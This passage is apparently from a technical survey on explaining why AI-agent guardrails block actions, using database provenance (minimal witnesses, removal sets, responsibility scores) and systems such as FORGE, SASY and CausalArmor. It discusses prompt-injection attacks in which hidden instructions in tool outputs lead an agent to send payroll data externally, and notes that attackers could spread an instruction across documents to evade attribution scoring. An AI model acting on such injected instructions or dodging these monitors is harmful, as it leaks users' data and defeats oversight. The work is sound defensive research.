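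Lists of failed conditions suit a developer who wants to know why an existing approval or scan didn't count, while repairs and abduction suit someone who wants to know what would allow the action. Lee and colleagues say their graphs of failed derivations also contain enough information to extract repairs, although someone still has to choose which repairs are realistic.

### Paired variables for presence and absence

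The provenance polynomials described earlier have a variable for each input fact but no way to record that a derivation relied on a missing one. Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, give each fact two variables, p for its presence and p̄ for its absence. A fact can't be both present and absent, so they add the law

p·p̄ = 0.

Before computing the polynomial, the method moves every "not" inwards until it applies only to input facts. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", which turns a product into a sum. "No scan covers e3" becomes "the first candidate fails, and the second fails, and so on", which turns a sum into a product.

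For the push gate, let p stand for IsPush(a), f for RecentEdit(e3), g for PassedScan(s) and c for DependsOn(s, e3). If s is the only candidate scan, Uncovered(e3) has the annotation

f·(f̄ + ḡ + c̄) = f·ḡ + f·c̄.

The term f·f̄ disappears because of the new law. The scan did pass in the actual record, so ḡ is 0 and only f·c̄ remains. The same calculation gives 0 for e1 and e2, since the scan passed and depends on both. The denial therefore has the annotation

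p·f·c̄,

which stands for the push, the third edit and the missing dependence of the scan on that edit. The polynomial contains the same failed condition that PUG would report, together with the facts that are present.

An absence can also carry a value, such as a confidence. Grädel and Tannen give an example of a three-node network where some links are present with a confidence of 0.9 and two are absent with a confidence of 0.6. A conclusion that rests on one link of each kind has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A guardrail could similarly assign less than full confidence to a missing approval if its recording software sometimes loses events. However, the confidences of a fact and of its absence must multiply to 0, so at least one of them has to be 0. The guardrail must therefore first determine whether the approval is present, and can't assign 0.7 to its presence and 0.3 to its absence.

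The same polynomials can be used to search for repairs. Grädel and Tannen leave some facts open by keeping both variables of each pair. Each term of the result then describes a combination of present and absent facts that makes the desired statement true. In their three-node network, leaving five possible links open produces 34 terms.

For the push gate, we can fix everything that has already happened and leave open only a future scan t. Let g′ stand for PassedScan(t) and d for DependsOn(t, e3). After absorption, the condition for the push to escape denial is

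g′·d.

So the new scan must pass and must come after e3. If RecentEdit(e3) had also been left open, the result would also contain the term f̄, which means that e3 never happened. Choosing which facts to leave open has the same effect as removing the first three rows of the table of repairs. *Semiring Provenance for Büchi Games* (2021) uses paired variables with absorption in this way for a type of game played on a graph, and reads all the minimal repairs directly from the terms.

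The 2017 method covers first-order logic, which has no recursion. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) extends it to logics with fixed points, which can express recursive rules with negation. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) further develops the algebra for these logics and mentions repairing missing answers and violated database constraints as applications of paired variables.

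### When no rule allows the action

In a default denial, the rules derive neither Allow(a) nor Deny(a). The missing Deny(a) shows only that the block came from the default. The explanation must answer a why-not question, which is why the rules did not derive Allow(a).

*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) separates two situations in which a policy gives no verdict on an action. If the policy has no rules about the action, the explanation is that the policy doesn't cover it. If it has such rules but none fired, the explanation has to include why each one didn't fire. The user needs the policy writer to add a rule in the first situation, but might only need a missing approval in the second.

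Palumbo and colleagues provide an example of the second situation. They applied FORGE to a system of several agents that study drug side effects using a database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An Allow rule permits a query to the database if three conditions hold:

- The query comes from the agent responsible for FDA data.
- A supervisor has approved the use of the data in the same agent session.
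- The user has the role `fda-access`.

In 15 trials, FORGE blocked 40 queries because each delegation to the FDA agent started a new session that needed its own approval. If the log contains an approval from an earlier session, the message "no approval" would puzzle a developer reading that log. A list of failed conditions would show that the approval exists, the agent and the user's role are correct, and only the link between the query and an approval in the same session is missing.

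Any Allow rule could have let the action through, so a complete explanation has to cover why each one failed. Many of these failures will be irrelevant. If a policy has one rule for reading files and another for sending emails, the file rule fails for every email because it covers a different tool, and there is nothing to fix. It makes sense to show only the rules for the requested tool, starting with those that have the fewest failed conditions.

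The way a rule expresses a condition can also affect what the explanation contains. One of FORGE's Allow rules permits an email only if the recipient's clearance is at least as high as the agent's. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* doesn't count an assignment of values that violates a comparison as even a failed derivation. If an email were blocked because the recipient's clearance was too low, the explanation would therefore have no failed condition to list. If the rule's author moves the comparison into a separate predicate, such as RecipientCleared(a), the missing fact appears as the failed condition.

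The guardrail must also check a repair for a default denial against the Deny rules, because a fact that completes an Allow rule doesn't help if it also makes a Deny rule fire. It can do this by adding the proposed facts to a copy of the record and evaluating all the rules again.

### A threshold on unchecked edits

The push gate lets an agent make many edits and scan them all at the end, when errors are harder to trace. Palumbo and colleagues therefore add a rule that blocks further edits once unchecked edits total more than 1,000 lines.

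```
Total(n)  :- n = sum size : { UncoveredSize(e, size) }.
Overdue() :- Total(n), n > 1000.
Deny(a)   :- IsEdit(a), Overdue().
```

Suppose the agent has made unchecked edits of 700, 200 and 400 lines, in that order, and now requests another. The engine adds up the sizes, gets 1,300, which exceeds the threshold, and blocks the new edit. The lineage of the total contains all three edits.

But the denial requires only that the total exceed 1,000, and some of the edits may be enough for that.

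| Edits included | Total lines | Above 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 and 400 | 1,100 | yes |
| 700 and 200 | 900 | no |
| 400 and 200 | 600 | no |
| 700, 400 and 200 | 1,300 | yes, but the 200-line edit is unnecessary |

No single edit exceeds the threshold, so the only minimal set is the 700-line and 400-line edits together. The engine never calculated their total of 1,100. With positive rules, every minimal witness is the support of a derivation on the full record. This isn't true of a sum, because the only derivation on the full record uses the total of 1,300 and therefore all three edits.

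The deletion procedure still works here if the guardrail determines which edits are unchecked before the procedure starts. Edit sizes are never negative, so removing an edit can't raise the total. The procedure removes the 200-line edit and keeps the other two, whatever order it tests them in. The full explanation also includes the requested edit and the fact that no passing scan followed either of the two large edits.

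Minimal sets are less helpful when the edits are similar in size. If the agent had made ten unchecked edits before the block, nine of 110 lines and a last one of 150, the total would be 1,140. Any nine edits that include the 150-line one exceed the 1,000-line limit, so there are nine minimal sets that differ only in which small edit they omit. The sentence "ten unchecked edits add up to 1,140 lines, and the limit is 1,000" is shorter than any of these sets and shows more clearly how far the agent is over the limit.

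## Is a minimal set of events the cause of the block?

A minimal set of events is enough to make the rule fire, but the rule might still fire without some of those events. In the vendor email example, the vendor document (r1) and the payroll file (r3) are enough for the denial, but removing the vendor document would not prevent it as long as the web page (r2) remains.

### Removal sets

A removal set is a set of events whose removal stops the rules from deriving the denial. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a removal set. As in the deletion procedure, removing an event deletes its labels but not its edges, and the email itself can't be removed. The vendor email has two minimal removal sets, {r3} and {r1, r2}. The email carries no secret once the payroll file (r3) is removed, and no taint once both outside sources (r1 and r2) are removed.

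Minimal removal sets can be derived from the minimal sets of events, which here are {r1, r3} and {r2, r3}. A removal set must contain at least one event from each of these, because any minimal set left intact would still be enough for the denial. A set that meets this condition is called a hitting set. Any hitting set is also a removal set, because removing its events leaves no minimal set complete. The minimal removal sets here are therefore {r3} and {r1, r2}. The relation also holds in the other direction, since the minimal hitting sets of {r3} and {r1, r2} are {r1, r3} and {r2, r3}. Both directions require rules without negation.

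The factored how-provenance contains both kinds of set. For the vendor email, replacing labels with events gives (r1 + r2)·r3. Multiplying this out lists the sets of events that make the rule fire. Removing every event in any one factor stops the rule from firing, because the product becomes 0. In the record with the customer complaint, r5, the expression is (r1 + r2 + r5)·(r3 + r5), so the minimal removal sets are {r1, r2, r5} and {r3, r5}. The complaint is in both because it is enough for a denial by itself.

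The list of minimal witnesses can be much longer or much shorter than the list of minimal removal sets. If a rule blocks an agent after any two risky tool calls, then ten such calls give 45 minimal witnesses, one for each pair, but only ten minimal removal sets, each of which leaves a single call. The vendor email example, counted in facts, has two minimal witnesses and seven minimal removal sets. Three of these removal sets contain one fact each (x, s3 or d3), and the other four pair u1 or d1 with u2 or d2.

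Removal sets of edges show how much of the record would have to be wrong for the taint to be mistaken. In the example with ten messages between the vendor document and the email, 1,024 paths carry the taint, but deleting eleven edges breaks them all. A standard minimum cut calculation finds this number without listing the paths. A developer who disputes the block by claiming that the vendor document never influenced the email would have to refute at least eleven edges.

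### Responsibility

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, define what it means for a stored fact to cause a query result. They separate possible causes from background facts, and the person asking can choose which facts are which. A fact is a counterfactual cause if removing it alone makes the result disappear. It is an actual cause if removing some set of other facts, called a contingency set, leaves the result in place but makes the fact a counterfactual cause.

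If we treat the edges as background, the payroll file is a counterfactual cause of the denial. The vendor document is an actual cause with the contingency set {r2}, because the denial depends on the vendor document once the web page is removed. The web page is also an actual cause, because the denial depends on it once the vendor document is removed.

Responsibility ranks the causes. Chockler and Halpern introduced the idea in *Responsibility and blame*, and Meliou and colleagues adapt it to databases as

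responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set).

The payroll file needs no contingency, so it scores 1. The vendor document and the web page each need one other event to be removed first, so each scores 1/2.

Meliou and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a film database. A user asks for the genres of films directed by someone named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's fantasy and horror, and is surprised to find "Musical" in the answer. The film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton rank first, with a score of 1/3 each. *Manon Lescaut*, a film by Humphrey Burton, ranks last with 1/5. With the three directors near the top, the user can see that the query was ambiguous, which would be harder to notice in an unranked list.

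A fact is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal witness, so a fact that appears in the lineage but in no minimal witness is not a cause. Suppose we remove every possible cause outside a minimal witness that contains the fact. Every other minimal witness then loses at least one fact, so only the chosen one remains, and the result depends on each fact in it. Meliou and colleagues prove this for queries without recursion, but the argument also works for recursive rules without negation.

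Responsibility also equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains the event. For the email rules with fixed edges, computing it only takes counting. If the email depends on four untrusted items and one separate sensitive file, each untrusted item scores 1/4 and the file scores 1. But Meliou and colleagues prove that computing responsibility is NP-hard for a query that looks for two linked items from the same list, so it would also be NP-hard for a guardrail rule that blocks whenever two risky events are linked.

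A high score means that an event was close to being necessary, but the event may not be enough for a denial by itself. In the record with the complaint, the complaint and the payroll file both score 1/2, but only the complaint is enough by itself. Scores also depend on how the software divides the record into events. If it had stored the web page as three separate tool results, each untrusted, the vendor document's score would fall from 1/2 to 1/4 without any change to the document or its use.

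| Notion | Question it answers | Vendor email |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal set of events | Which events were enough to make the rule fire? | {r1, r3} or {r2, r3} |
| Minimal removal set | Which events would have to be absent to stop the rule? | {r3} or {r1, r2} |
| Actual cause | Could the denial depend on this event if some others were absent? | yes for r1, r2 and r3 |
| Responsibility | How few others would have to be absent first? | r3: 1; r1 and r2: 1/2 |

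A user who wants to retry the task needs the removal sets, which show that the agent must avoid either the payroll file or both outside sources. One minimal witness is enough for an auditor to confirm that the block followed the rules.

### Disagreements about "cause"

Philosophers disagree about cases like the vendor document and the web page, where either event alone would have been enough. On the simplest counterfactual view, which Meliou and colleagues trace to Hume, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that test, neither outside source caused the taint, even though there was no other cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition, which Meliou and colleagues build on, uses contingencies to avoid this result.

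People's intuitions are also split. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult test questions for language models, includes a story in which a detector goes off if at least one person enters a room. Billy and Suzy both enter, but Billy had been asked to be there. Of the 25 people who answered the causal question, 15 said yes and 10 said no, and the benchmark labels the case ambiguous. If the user had asked the agent to read the vendor document and the agent had opened the web page unprompted, some people would blame only the web page. Responsibility does not depend on such expectations, so it is 1/2 for both the document and the web page.

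It also scores one event at a time, so the pair {r1, r2} has no score of its own. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) notes that Chockler and Halpern's original definition had the same restriction, and extends the definition to causes with several parts.

Halpern and Pearl also describe a situation with a causal network, which can represent one event pre-empting another. The database version omits the network. The omission matters little for explaining why the rule fired, because the taint from the vendor document doesn't prevent the web page from tainting the email too. It matters more for explaining why the agent requested the email. If the agent had already decided to send it before opening the web page, most people would not call the web page a cause of the request.

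### Possible and actual influence

Witnesses and removal sets describe how the rules apply to the record, but the record's edges show only possible influence. Palumbo and colleagues accept unnecessary edges because these make the rules more likely to block, whereas a missing edge could hide an attack. A minimal witness can therefore include a document that the model read but ignored.

Edges leading to user messages are even less informative. FORGE records each new user message as depending on the latest message the user had seen, which Palumbo and colleagues describe as a convention, not a true causal claim. Suppose the agent summarises the vendor document and the user replies, "Now send the payroll totals to our accountant." The edge carries the taint from the summary to the user's request, so an explanation could list that request as a carrier of untrusted content.

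Unnecessary edges also lower the responsibility score of the actual cause. If the agent had read the vendor document and nineteen harmless web pages, and only the vendor document had affected the email, the record would still link all twenty to the email, and the vendor document would score 1/20.

An experiment by Palumbo and colleagues shows how much coarse tracking can affect an agent's work. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some tool outputs contain hidden instructions. FORGE enforced two policies on the same GPT-4o agent:

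- The context-wide policy, taken from a system called FIDES, labels everything in the agent's context. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the policy forbids any action with significant effects.
- The argument-level policy checks the individual values in a tool call. For example, an email may go to an address that appears in the user's request even if the agent has read untrusted content.

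The table gives the results for runs in which the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, which is itself a simple defence.

| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Context-wide | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Argument-level | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the argument-level policy. In the 485 runs without an attack, the context-wide policy blocked at least one action in 287, and the argument-level policy did so in 151.

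These figures measure over-blocking, and the experiment didn't test whether a denial named the right events. It didn't isolate the effect of finer tracking either, because the argument-level policy also checks whether the user asked for a particular kind of action, such as a deletion.

Finer rules can still make an explanation more informative. The seven facts of the vendor email are consistent with both a hidden instruction and an innocent reply. The argument-level policy can separate these cases if the user gave the vendor's address and the hidden instruction gave a different one. Its explanation for a block would include the address and the fact that no trusted source contains it. But because the policy only compares values, it couldn't show which copy of the address the model had used if the same address appeared in both the request and the vendor document.

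### Facts that a classifier supplied

A proof tree stops at input facts, and some of those facts are judgments made by a classifier or a language model. FORGE lets a rule call either one, and a threshold converts the answer to yes or no. With a threshold of 50%, a classifier produces the same fact, s3, whether its confidence that the payroll file is sensitive is 51% or 99%. Confidence annotations could preserve the percentage, and Palumbo and colleagues suggest that future policy languages should take such uncertainty into account in the decision.

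A percentage still doesn't explain the classifier's answer. The earlier data catalogue example gave two reasons for s3, one based on the restricted finance folder and one on a scanner that had found salaries. A developer can trace the first reason to the folder's settings. If the scanner is a neural network, query provenance can show only that it returned "yes". The log can also record the scanner's version and the text it examined, so the developer can repeat the test, but finding which words led to the answer takes a different kind of analysis.

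The same difficulty affects missing facts. In the AgentDojo policy, an outside function determines whether the user requested a deletion. If it misreads the request, the explanation will list the user's consent as missing, which the user would dispute, and nothing in the derivation will resolve the dispute.

### Correct explanations of wrong decisions

Palumbo and colleagues describe a case in which both a rule and a classifier-like check were at fault. A language model translated an airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and each version then guarded a customer-service agent in 15 trials. Eight of the 75 trials failed, seven of them on one task in which the guardrail blocked a legitimate cancellation.

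The written policy requires a covered reason, meaning one the insurance accepts, only when a customer relies on travel insurance to cancel. The main fault was that the translated rules required a covered reason for every cancellation. The check for reasons in the conversation also failed to recognise the customer's wording. The hand-written version of the policy had the same weakness in its check but allowed the cancellation on other grounds.

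Query provenance would explain a block of this kind by the requested cancellation and the absence of a recognised reason. That would correctly explain why the rule fired, even though the decision to block was wrong. One might object that such an explanation lends authority to a mistake, since a customer who sees a precise derivation may well assume that the airline's policy requires the block.

For a developer, however, an explanation should expose the faulty fact or rule. Comparing the missing reason with the conversation would reveal the faulty check, and comparing the rule with the written policy would reveal the faulty translation. Earlier testing had revealed neither. The translated rules had matched a language-model judge on every recorded decision, but the recorded runs contained only three attempts to cancel. The judge had classified all three as violations, so a rule that forbade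 every cancellation would also have passed.

Responsibility can help the developer decide what to check first. In the vendor email, x, s3 and d3 each have a responsibility of 1, so an error in any of them would overturn the denial, while an error in u1 alone would not.

This kind of debugging starts from a block, so it can't reveal errors that let a harmful action through. FORGE's guarantee assumes the recorded facts are accurate, and Palumbo and colleagues note that the record can be incomplete if one instrumented operation starts several tasks at once. If the missing edge is d3, the rules derive no denial, so there is no block to explain.

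### Testing what influenced the request

Finding out whether the model actually used the vendor document requires an experiment on the model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking the agent for its reasons is unreliable, because a model under an attacker's influence can invent a justification. AttriGuard and several other systems from 2026 instead change part of the model's input and check whether it still requests the same action.

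AttriGuard repeats each step with the agent's earlier actions unchanged but the tool outputs rewritten to sound less like commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral, third-person description of the request. If the agent no longer requests an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original one. In tests with four models, this stopped all the standard attacks, reduced ordinary task performance by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5. This method shows whether the tool outputs as a whole caused the call, but not which document did.

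Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score documents individually. They remove the user's request or one tool result at a time and measure

log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without that item).

If removing the vendor document lowers the probability of the email from 0.8 to 0.02, the document scores about 3.7. CausalArmor divides this score by the length of the call and intervenes if a tool result scores higher than the user's request. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so a smaller model computes them. Strictly speaking, the score describes the smaller model's behaviour.

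Removing one item at a time has the same problem as the case with two sources of taint. If the vendor document and the web page contained the same hidden instruction, removing either might barely change the probability, and both could score low. In Meliou and colleagues' terms, this test can find counterfactual causes but does not try contingencies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some effects may appear only when several items change together, and suggest testing groups of items.

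*AgentSentry* (2026) repeats a step under all four combinations of the user's input being intact or masked and the tool content being intact or sanitised, and measures how often the agent still takes the action in each. If the agent still takes the action when the user's input is masked, but stops when the tool content is sanitised, that content probably caused the action.

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), comes closest to testing a single edge such as d1. It first looks for content that the agent visibly carried from a source to an action. If it finds none, it removes or alters the source and assesses whether the action would still occur. On a new benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a FIDES-style baseline. F1 accounts for both missed links and false alarms. Unlike the AgentDojo comparison, this benchmark measures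 how accurately a system identifies influence.

These experiments and the rule-based removal sets involve different changes. Suppose the vendor document contains a hidden instruction to send salary data, and the web page is harmless.

| Event removed | Would the model still request an email? | Would the rules still deny the recorded email? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor document (r1) | probably not | yes, because of the web page |
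| Web page (r2) | probably | yes, because of the vendor document |
| Payroll file (r3) | possibly, but without the salary data | no |

The vendor document matters most for the request, and the payroll file for the denial. The last column concerns the email already in the record and doesn't predict what the agent would do in a new run.

A guardrail could use both kinds of evidence by basing its verdict on the cautious edges and testing the documents in a witness only after a block. The explanation could then mark the vendor document as a likely influence on the request and the web page as merely present. Deleting the edges of low-scoring documents would be riskier, since an attacker could spread an instruction over several documents so that none scores highly by itself.

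## What do current guardrails report, and what could provenance add?

After blocking an action, a guardrail can return anything from one word to a complete proof. For the vendor email, six levels of detail might look like this.

| Level | What the guardrail could return |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "Denied." |
| Rule name | "Denied by the rule toxic_flow." |
| Author's message | "Do not email sensitive data outside the company after reading untrusted content." |
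| Conditions | "External send: yes. Tainted: yes. Carries a secret: yes." |
| Events | "The web page and the payroll file were enough for the block." |
| Derivation | The proof tree that leads from x, u2, d2, s3 and d3 to Deny(a) |

The first four replies would be the same for every email this rule blocks, because a Deny rule fires only when all its conditions hold. Only the last two depend on what happened in the run, so only they need provenance.

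### FORGE and its denial trace

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that FORGE first circulated under the name PCAS. Some papers still use the older name. FORGE consists of code that observes the agent, a service that stores the event graph, and a monitor that evaluates the rules.

The observing code wraps the functions through which an agent framework calls its model and runs its tools. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so a tool that contacts a website directly can't avoid the check. Each wrapper records the new event and the earlier events that contributed to it, and the storage service turns these records into nodes and edges.

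When the agent requests an action, the monitor follows these steps:

1. It finds the message in which the model made the request.
2. It waits until the rule engine has received the whole history behind that message. Every update to the event graph carries a sequence number, so the engine can tell whether its copy is complete enough.
3. It collects facts about the action and its arguments, the verified identity and roles of whoever is making the request, and the event graph.
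4. The Soufflé engine applies the rules to these facts.
5. If the rules derive Deny(a), the monitor blocks the action and returns a denial trace. Otherwise the Allow rules and the default decide.

With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, or 0.72 milliseconds including communication with the agent's software.

The function that produces the denial trace receives the action and all the facts from the evaluation. Together with the rules, those facts are enough to rebuild a proof tree. But the algorithm doesn't specify what a trace contains, and the examples Palumbo and colleagues give are short prepared texts. When the toxic-flow rule blocks an email, the agent receives the tool's name, the sentence "Action would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input", and a suggestion not to email external addresses. For a blocked `git push`,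 it receives a note that some edits lack a security scan and a suggestion to run the scanner on all recent changes.

Neither text identifies a specific event. This does little harm at the push gate, because scanning all recent changes is the right next step whichever edit was unchecked. It matters more for the email, because the reader can't tell which file was sensitive or which source was untrusted. The email text also goes beyond the evidence, since the rule establishes only that the email may depend on sensitive data, not that sending it would leak any.

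### Messages attached to rules

SASY is the product form of FORGE. Its *Policy Walkthrough* shows a rule's author supplying such texts as annotations in comments above the rule. The example below simplifies one of the walkthrough's airline rules.

```
// @deny_message: Only gold members can cancel without insurance
// @suggestion:   Consider adding travel insurance
Deny(a) :- IsCancel(a), Lookup("insurance", "no"),
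           not Lookup("membership", "gold").
```

Lookup("insurance", "no") means a reservation lookup returned "no" in the insurance field. When the rule blocks a cancellation, the agent receives the message and passes it to the customer. A separate rule blocks cancellations before any lookup, with a message to look up the reservation first. By writing two rules, the author gives different messages for a failed condition and a missing check without computing why-not provenance.

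A rule's author can write the message in plain language and include information that no derivation contains, such as the rule's purpose or whom to contact. But the author writes the message before the run, so it can't reflect what happens during the run. In the published rule, as in this simplified version, nothing links the lookup to the reservation being cancelled. Suppose a customer has two reservations, the agent looks up both, and only one has insurance. If the condition covers every lookup in the conversation, the uninsured reservation would block cancellation of the insured one. The message would then mislead the customer, while a witness containing the lookup result would include the reservation number, showing that the rule had matched the wrong reservation.

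SASY's plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives similar messages. SASY's *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* says that the plugin allows a call, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it, and instructs the agent to relay the reason. One of its thirteen groups of rules blocks outgoing commands while a secret is in the agent's context. In a suggested test, the user asks the agent to read a file of passwords and keys, which the plugin allows, and then to send data to a website, which the plugin blocks. In a long session, hundreds of events could separate the two steps, so a reason that named the file would save the user some searching.

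Invariant, another guardrail for agents, puts the error message inside the rule. One rule in Invariant Labs' rule-writing guide, *Advanced Guardrails*, matches an inbox result followed by a request to send an email. If a classifier finds a prompt injection in the inbox result, the rule raises an error with its author's message. The engine has to find both events to match the rule, so it has enough information to point to them. The guide doesn't specify whether the error includes their locations.

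### Rule names, conditions and data

General-purpose rule engines offer other kinds of detail. Cedar returns its decision with the identifiers of the policies that determined it. When Cedar blocks a request by default, the list is empty because no policy determined the result. Open Policy Agent, an engine widely used for cloud software, returns whatever data its rules produce, such as true or false, a message or a list of offending items. Developers can also request a trace of its evaluation. Palumbo and colleagues point out that both engines mainly use identities, groups and attributes of resources. Neither keeps an agent's event history, so either could name an event only if other software supplied that history as input.

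Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language for tools such as Terraform, gives more detail about conditions. HashiCorp's *Traces* describes output that lists each rule the engine evaluated, with the rule's value and position in the policy file. One example policy allows a run only on weekdays during opening hours. For a request on Sunday at 14:00, the trace shows that the opening-hours rule passed and the weekday rule failed.

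Sentinel's trace leaves out rules that the engine didn't need to evaluate. On Sunday at 20:00, the opening-hours rule would fail first, so the trace wouldn't include the weekday. Someone who tried again at 14:00 the next Sunday would then fail because of the weekday. A Sentinel rule can also return the data that violated it instead of just "false". An agent guardrail with this feature could return the events that violated a rule, if its rules had access to them.

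Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, compare the replies of eight earlier agent guardrails. One returns only a decision to admit or deny, another a fixed error text, and another a scripted reply. They list FORGE under its older name and classify its replies as templates. A system that checks rules with a logic solver returns a counter-model, a set of values that breaks the rule. The paper's own guardrail, PolicyGuard, uses a second language model to read the conversation, mark each policy requirement as met or not met, and write up to three sentences about what is missing.

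A list of conditions can leave out the original cause of a block. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts the calls that its guardrail blocks by the kind of check that failed, such as authorization, timing or the state of the data. In its medical tests, the guardrail refused to let the agent register a patient. Most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist, and the paper counts them as failures of state. An explanation such as "patient not found" would be correct for each of these calls, but to fix the problem, a developer would need to know that the patient was missing because of the earlier block.

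### Research that comes close to minimal witnesses

None of the guardrails described here is documented as computing a minimal witness for an action it has blocked. Other guardrails may do so, but the closest published work uses witnesses for different purposes.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) builds the necessary formula. In its example, an agent removes private data from the file a.txt, combines the result with b.txt and sends it to an outside vendor. The outgoing file is sensitive if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the removal failed. These two alternatives are the minimal witnesses for the leak. The paper uses them to calculate the risk, not to explain the verdict.

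Their example also shows that uncertain facts change what an explanation has to contain. The file a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9, b.txt is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. The researchers don't assume anything about whether these events are independent. In the worst case, the removal fails only when a.txt is sensitive and b.txt is not. The two ways to leak then never coincide, so their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to a total risk of 0.3.

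Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more. Neither way to leak reaches that threshold alone, so a single minimal witness doesn't explain the block. The explanation has to include both ways and their probabilities. The same problem arose with the limit of 1,000 unchecked lines, where no single edit was large enough to trigger the rule.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses a solver to construct minimal examples in which every action passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the policy. On a small model with eleven possible actions, the time to find one example stayed flat for runs of up to twelve steps, while the time to list all of them grew exponentially. These constructed examples don't explain a particular denial. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) requires the audit record of a decision to contain only the material needed to justify it. That is close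 to a minimal witness, but the decisions are about which statements an agent's stored memory supports, not which actions the agent may take.

### Data Flow Control

*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a way to restrict the database queries that agents write, using query provenance to reach the verdict itself. In its main example, an agent prepares a tax return by copying business expenses from a table of receipts. US tax law allows a deduction of at most 50% for meals. The following policy, slightly adapted from the published version, enforces that limit.

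```
SOURCE receipts
SINK expenses
CONSTRAINT receipts.category != 'meal'
        OR expenses.business_share <= 50
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The policy applies to any query that reads receipts and writes expenses. If a new expense comes from a meal receipt and claims more than 50%, the database leaves it out and the agent receives a warning. If the policy uses KILL instead of REMOVE, the database cancels the whole query and returns an error. DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the system, notes that ordinary access control can't enforce this rule because the agent has to read every receipt to do its job.

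The policies refer to the monomials of the provenance polynomial. Suppose a query combines a row t1 with the rows s1 and s2 and adds up their values. The database can combine the rows first, which gives t1·s1 + t1·s2, or add first, which gives t1·(s1 + s2). The two expressions are equal, but the first has four variable occurrences and the second has three. A policy that counted occurrences could therefore allow or block the same query depending on how the database ran it. The first version of the system, described in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), already avoided this by always using the expanded form.

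A query can also contain a needless join, which adds rows to the monomials without changing the output. If a policy requires every published figure to draw on at least two people's receipts, an agent might join the receipts table to itself just to bring in a second person. Data Flow Control checks the policy against each use of the table separately, so the use that draws on only one person would still fail.

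Recording provenance would slow queries down by anywhere from 20% to a factor of 10,000, according to Summers. The system therefore adds the policy's check to the query instead of storing provenance. If a policy requires the largest contributing value to exceed 3, for example, the rewritten query calculates that maximum alongside the requested sum, removes the rows that fail and drops the extra column. This works because the maximum is one of the calculations that a semiring can carry through a query. The measured overhead was about 0% on five database engines. In DAPLab's example, a query took 100.11 milliseconds instead of 100.

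The system keeps the maximum but not the rows behind it, which limits what it can explain. To name those rows, it would have to run the blocked query again and record their provenance. Only failed queries would need this extra work, as with a guardrail that computes explanations after the verdict.

Data Flow Control does not yet support negation or recursion, and it checks one query at a time. It could detect that an email draws directly on a payroll record in the database, but not that the data first passed through an agent's notes and summary. DAPLab is working on policies that cover tool calls and several steps of a run.

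### Two displays for the vendor email

With provenance, a guardrail could give the user a short message in which the names of the sources are links:

> The guardrail stopped this email because the recipient is outside the company and the agent had already read a **web page** and the **payroll file**. The agent had also read a **vendor document**, which would have led to the same block.

The web page comes first in the message because that route takes the least reading. The second sentence is there so the user knows that leaving out only the web page wouldn't help. The message uses "had already read" so that the user doesn't infer that either source shaped the email.

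A template can produce this message without a language model. The rule's author could write the wording once, as in SASY, and leave gaps for the names of an untrusted source and a sensitive one. These names have to come from the leaves of the proof tree, where UntrustedInput(r2) supplies the web page and SensitiveInput(r3) the payroll file, because the Deny rule's only variable, a, stands for the email. The template also needs a second version for when a single source is both untrusted and sensitive, such as the customer complaint.

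A developer needs the rule, the values of its variables, the alternatives and a proof tree that opens one branch at a time.

```
BLOCKED   send_email
Rule      Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
Binding   a = email to an outside address

Needed in every explanation:  x, s3, d3
And one of these:             u2, d2  (web page)
                              u1, d1  (vendor document)

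[-] Deny(a)
     |   ExternalSend(a)         x
     |-[-] Tainted(a)            2 derivations, showing 1
     |      |   DependsOn(a, r2)      d2
     |      |-[+] Tainted(r2)
     |-[-] HasSecret(a)          1 derivation
            |   DependsOn(a, r3)      d3
            |-[+] HasSecret(r3)
```

The lines in the middle are the factored how-provenance, x·s3·d3·(u1·d1 + u2·d2), in a more readable form.

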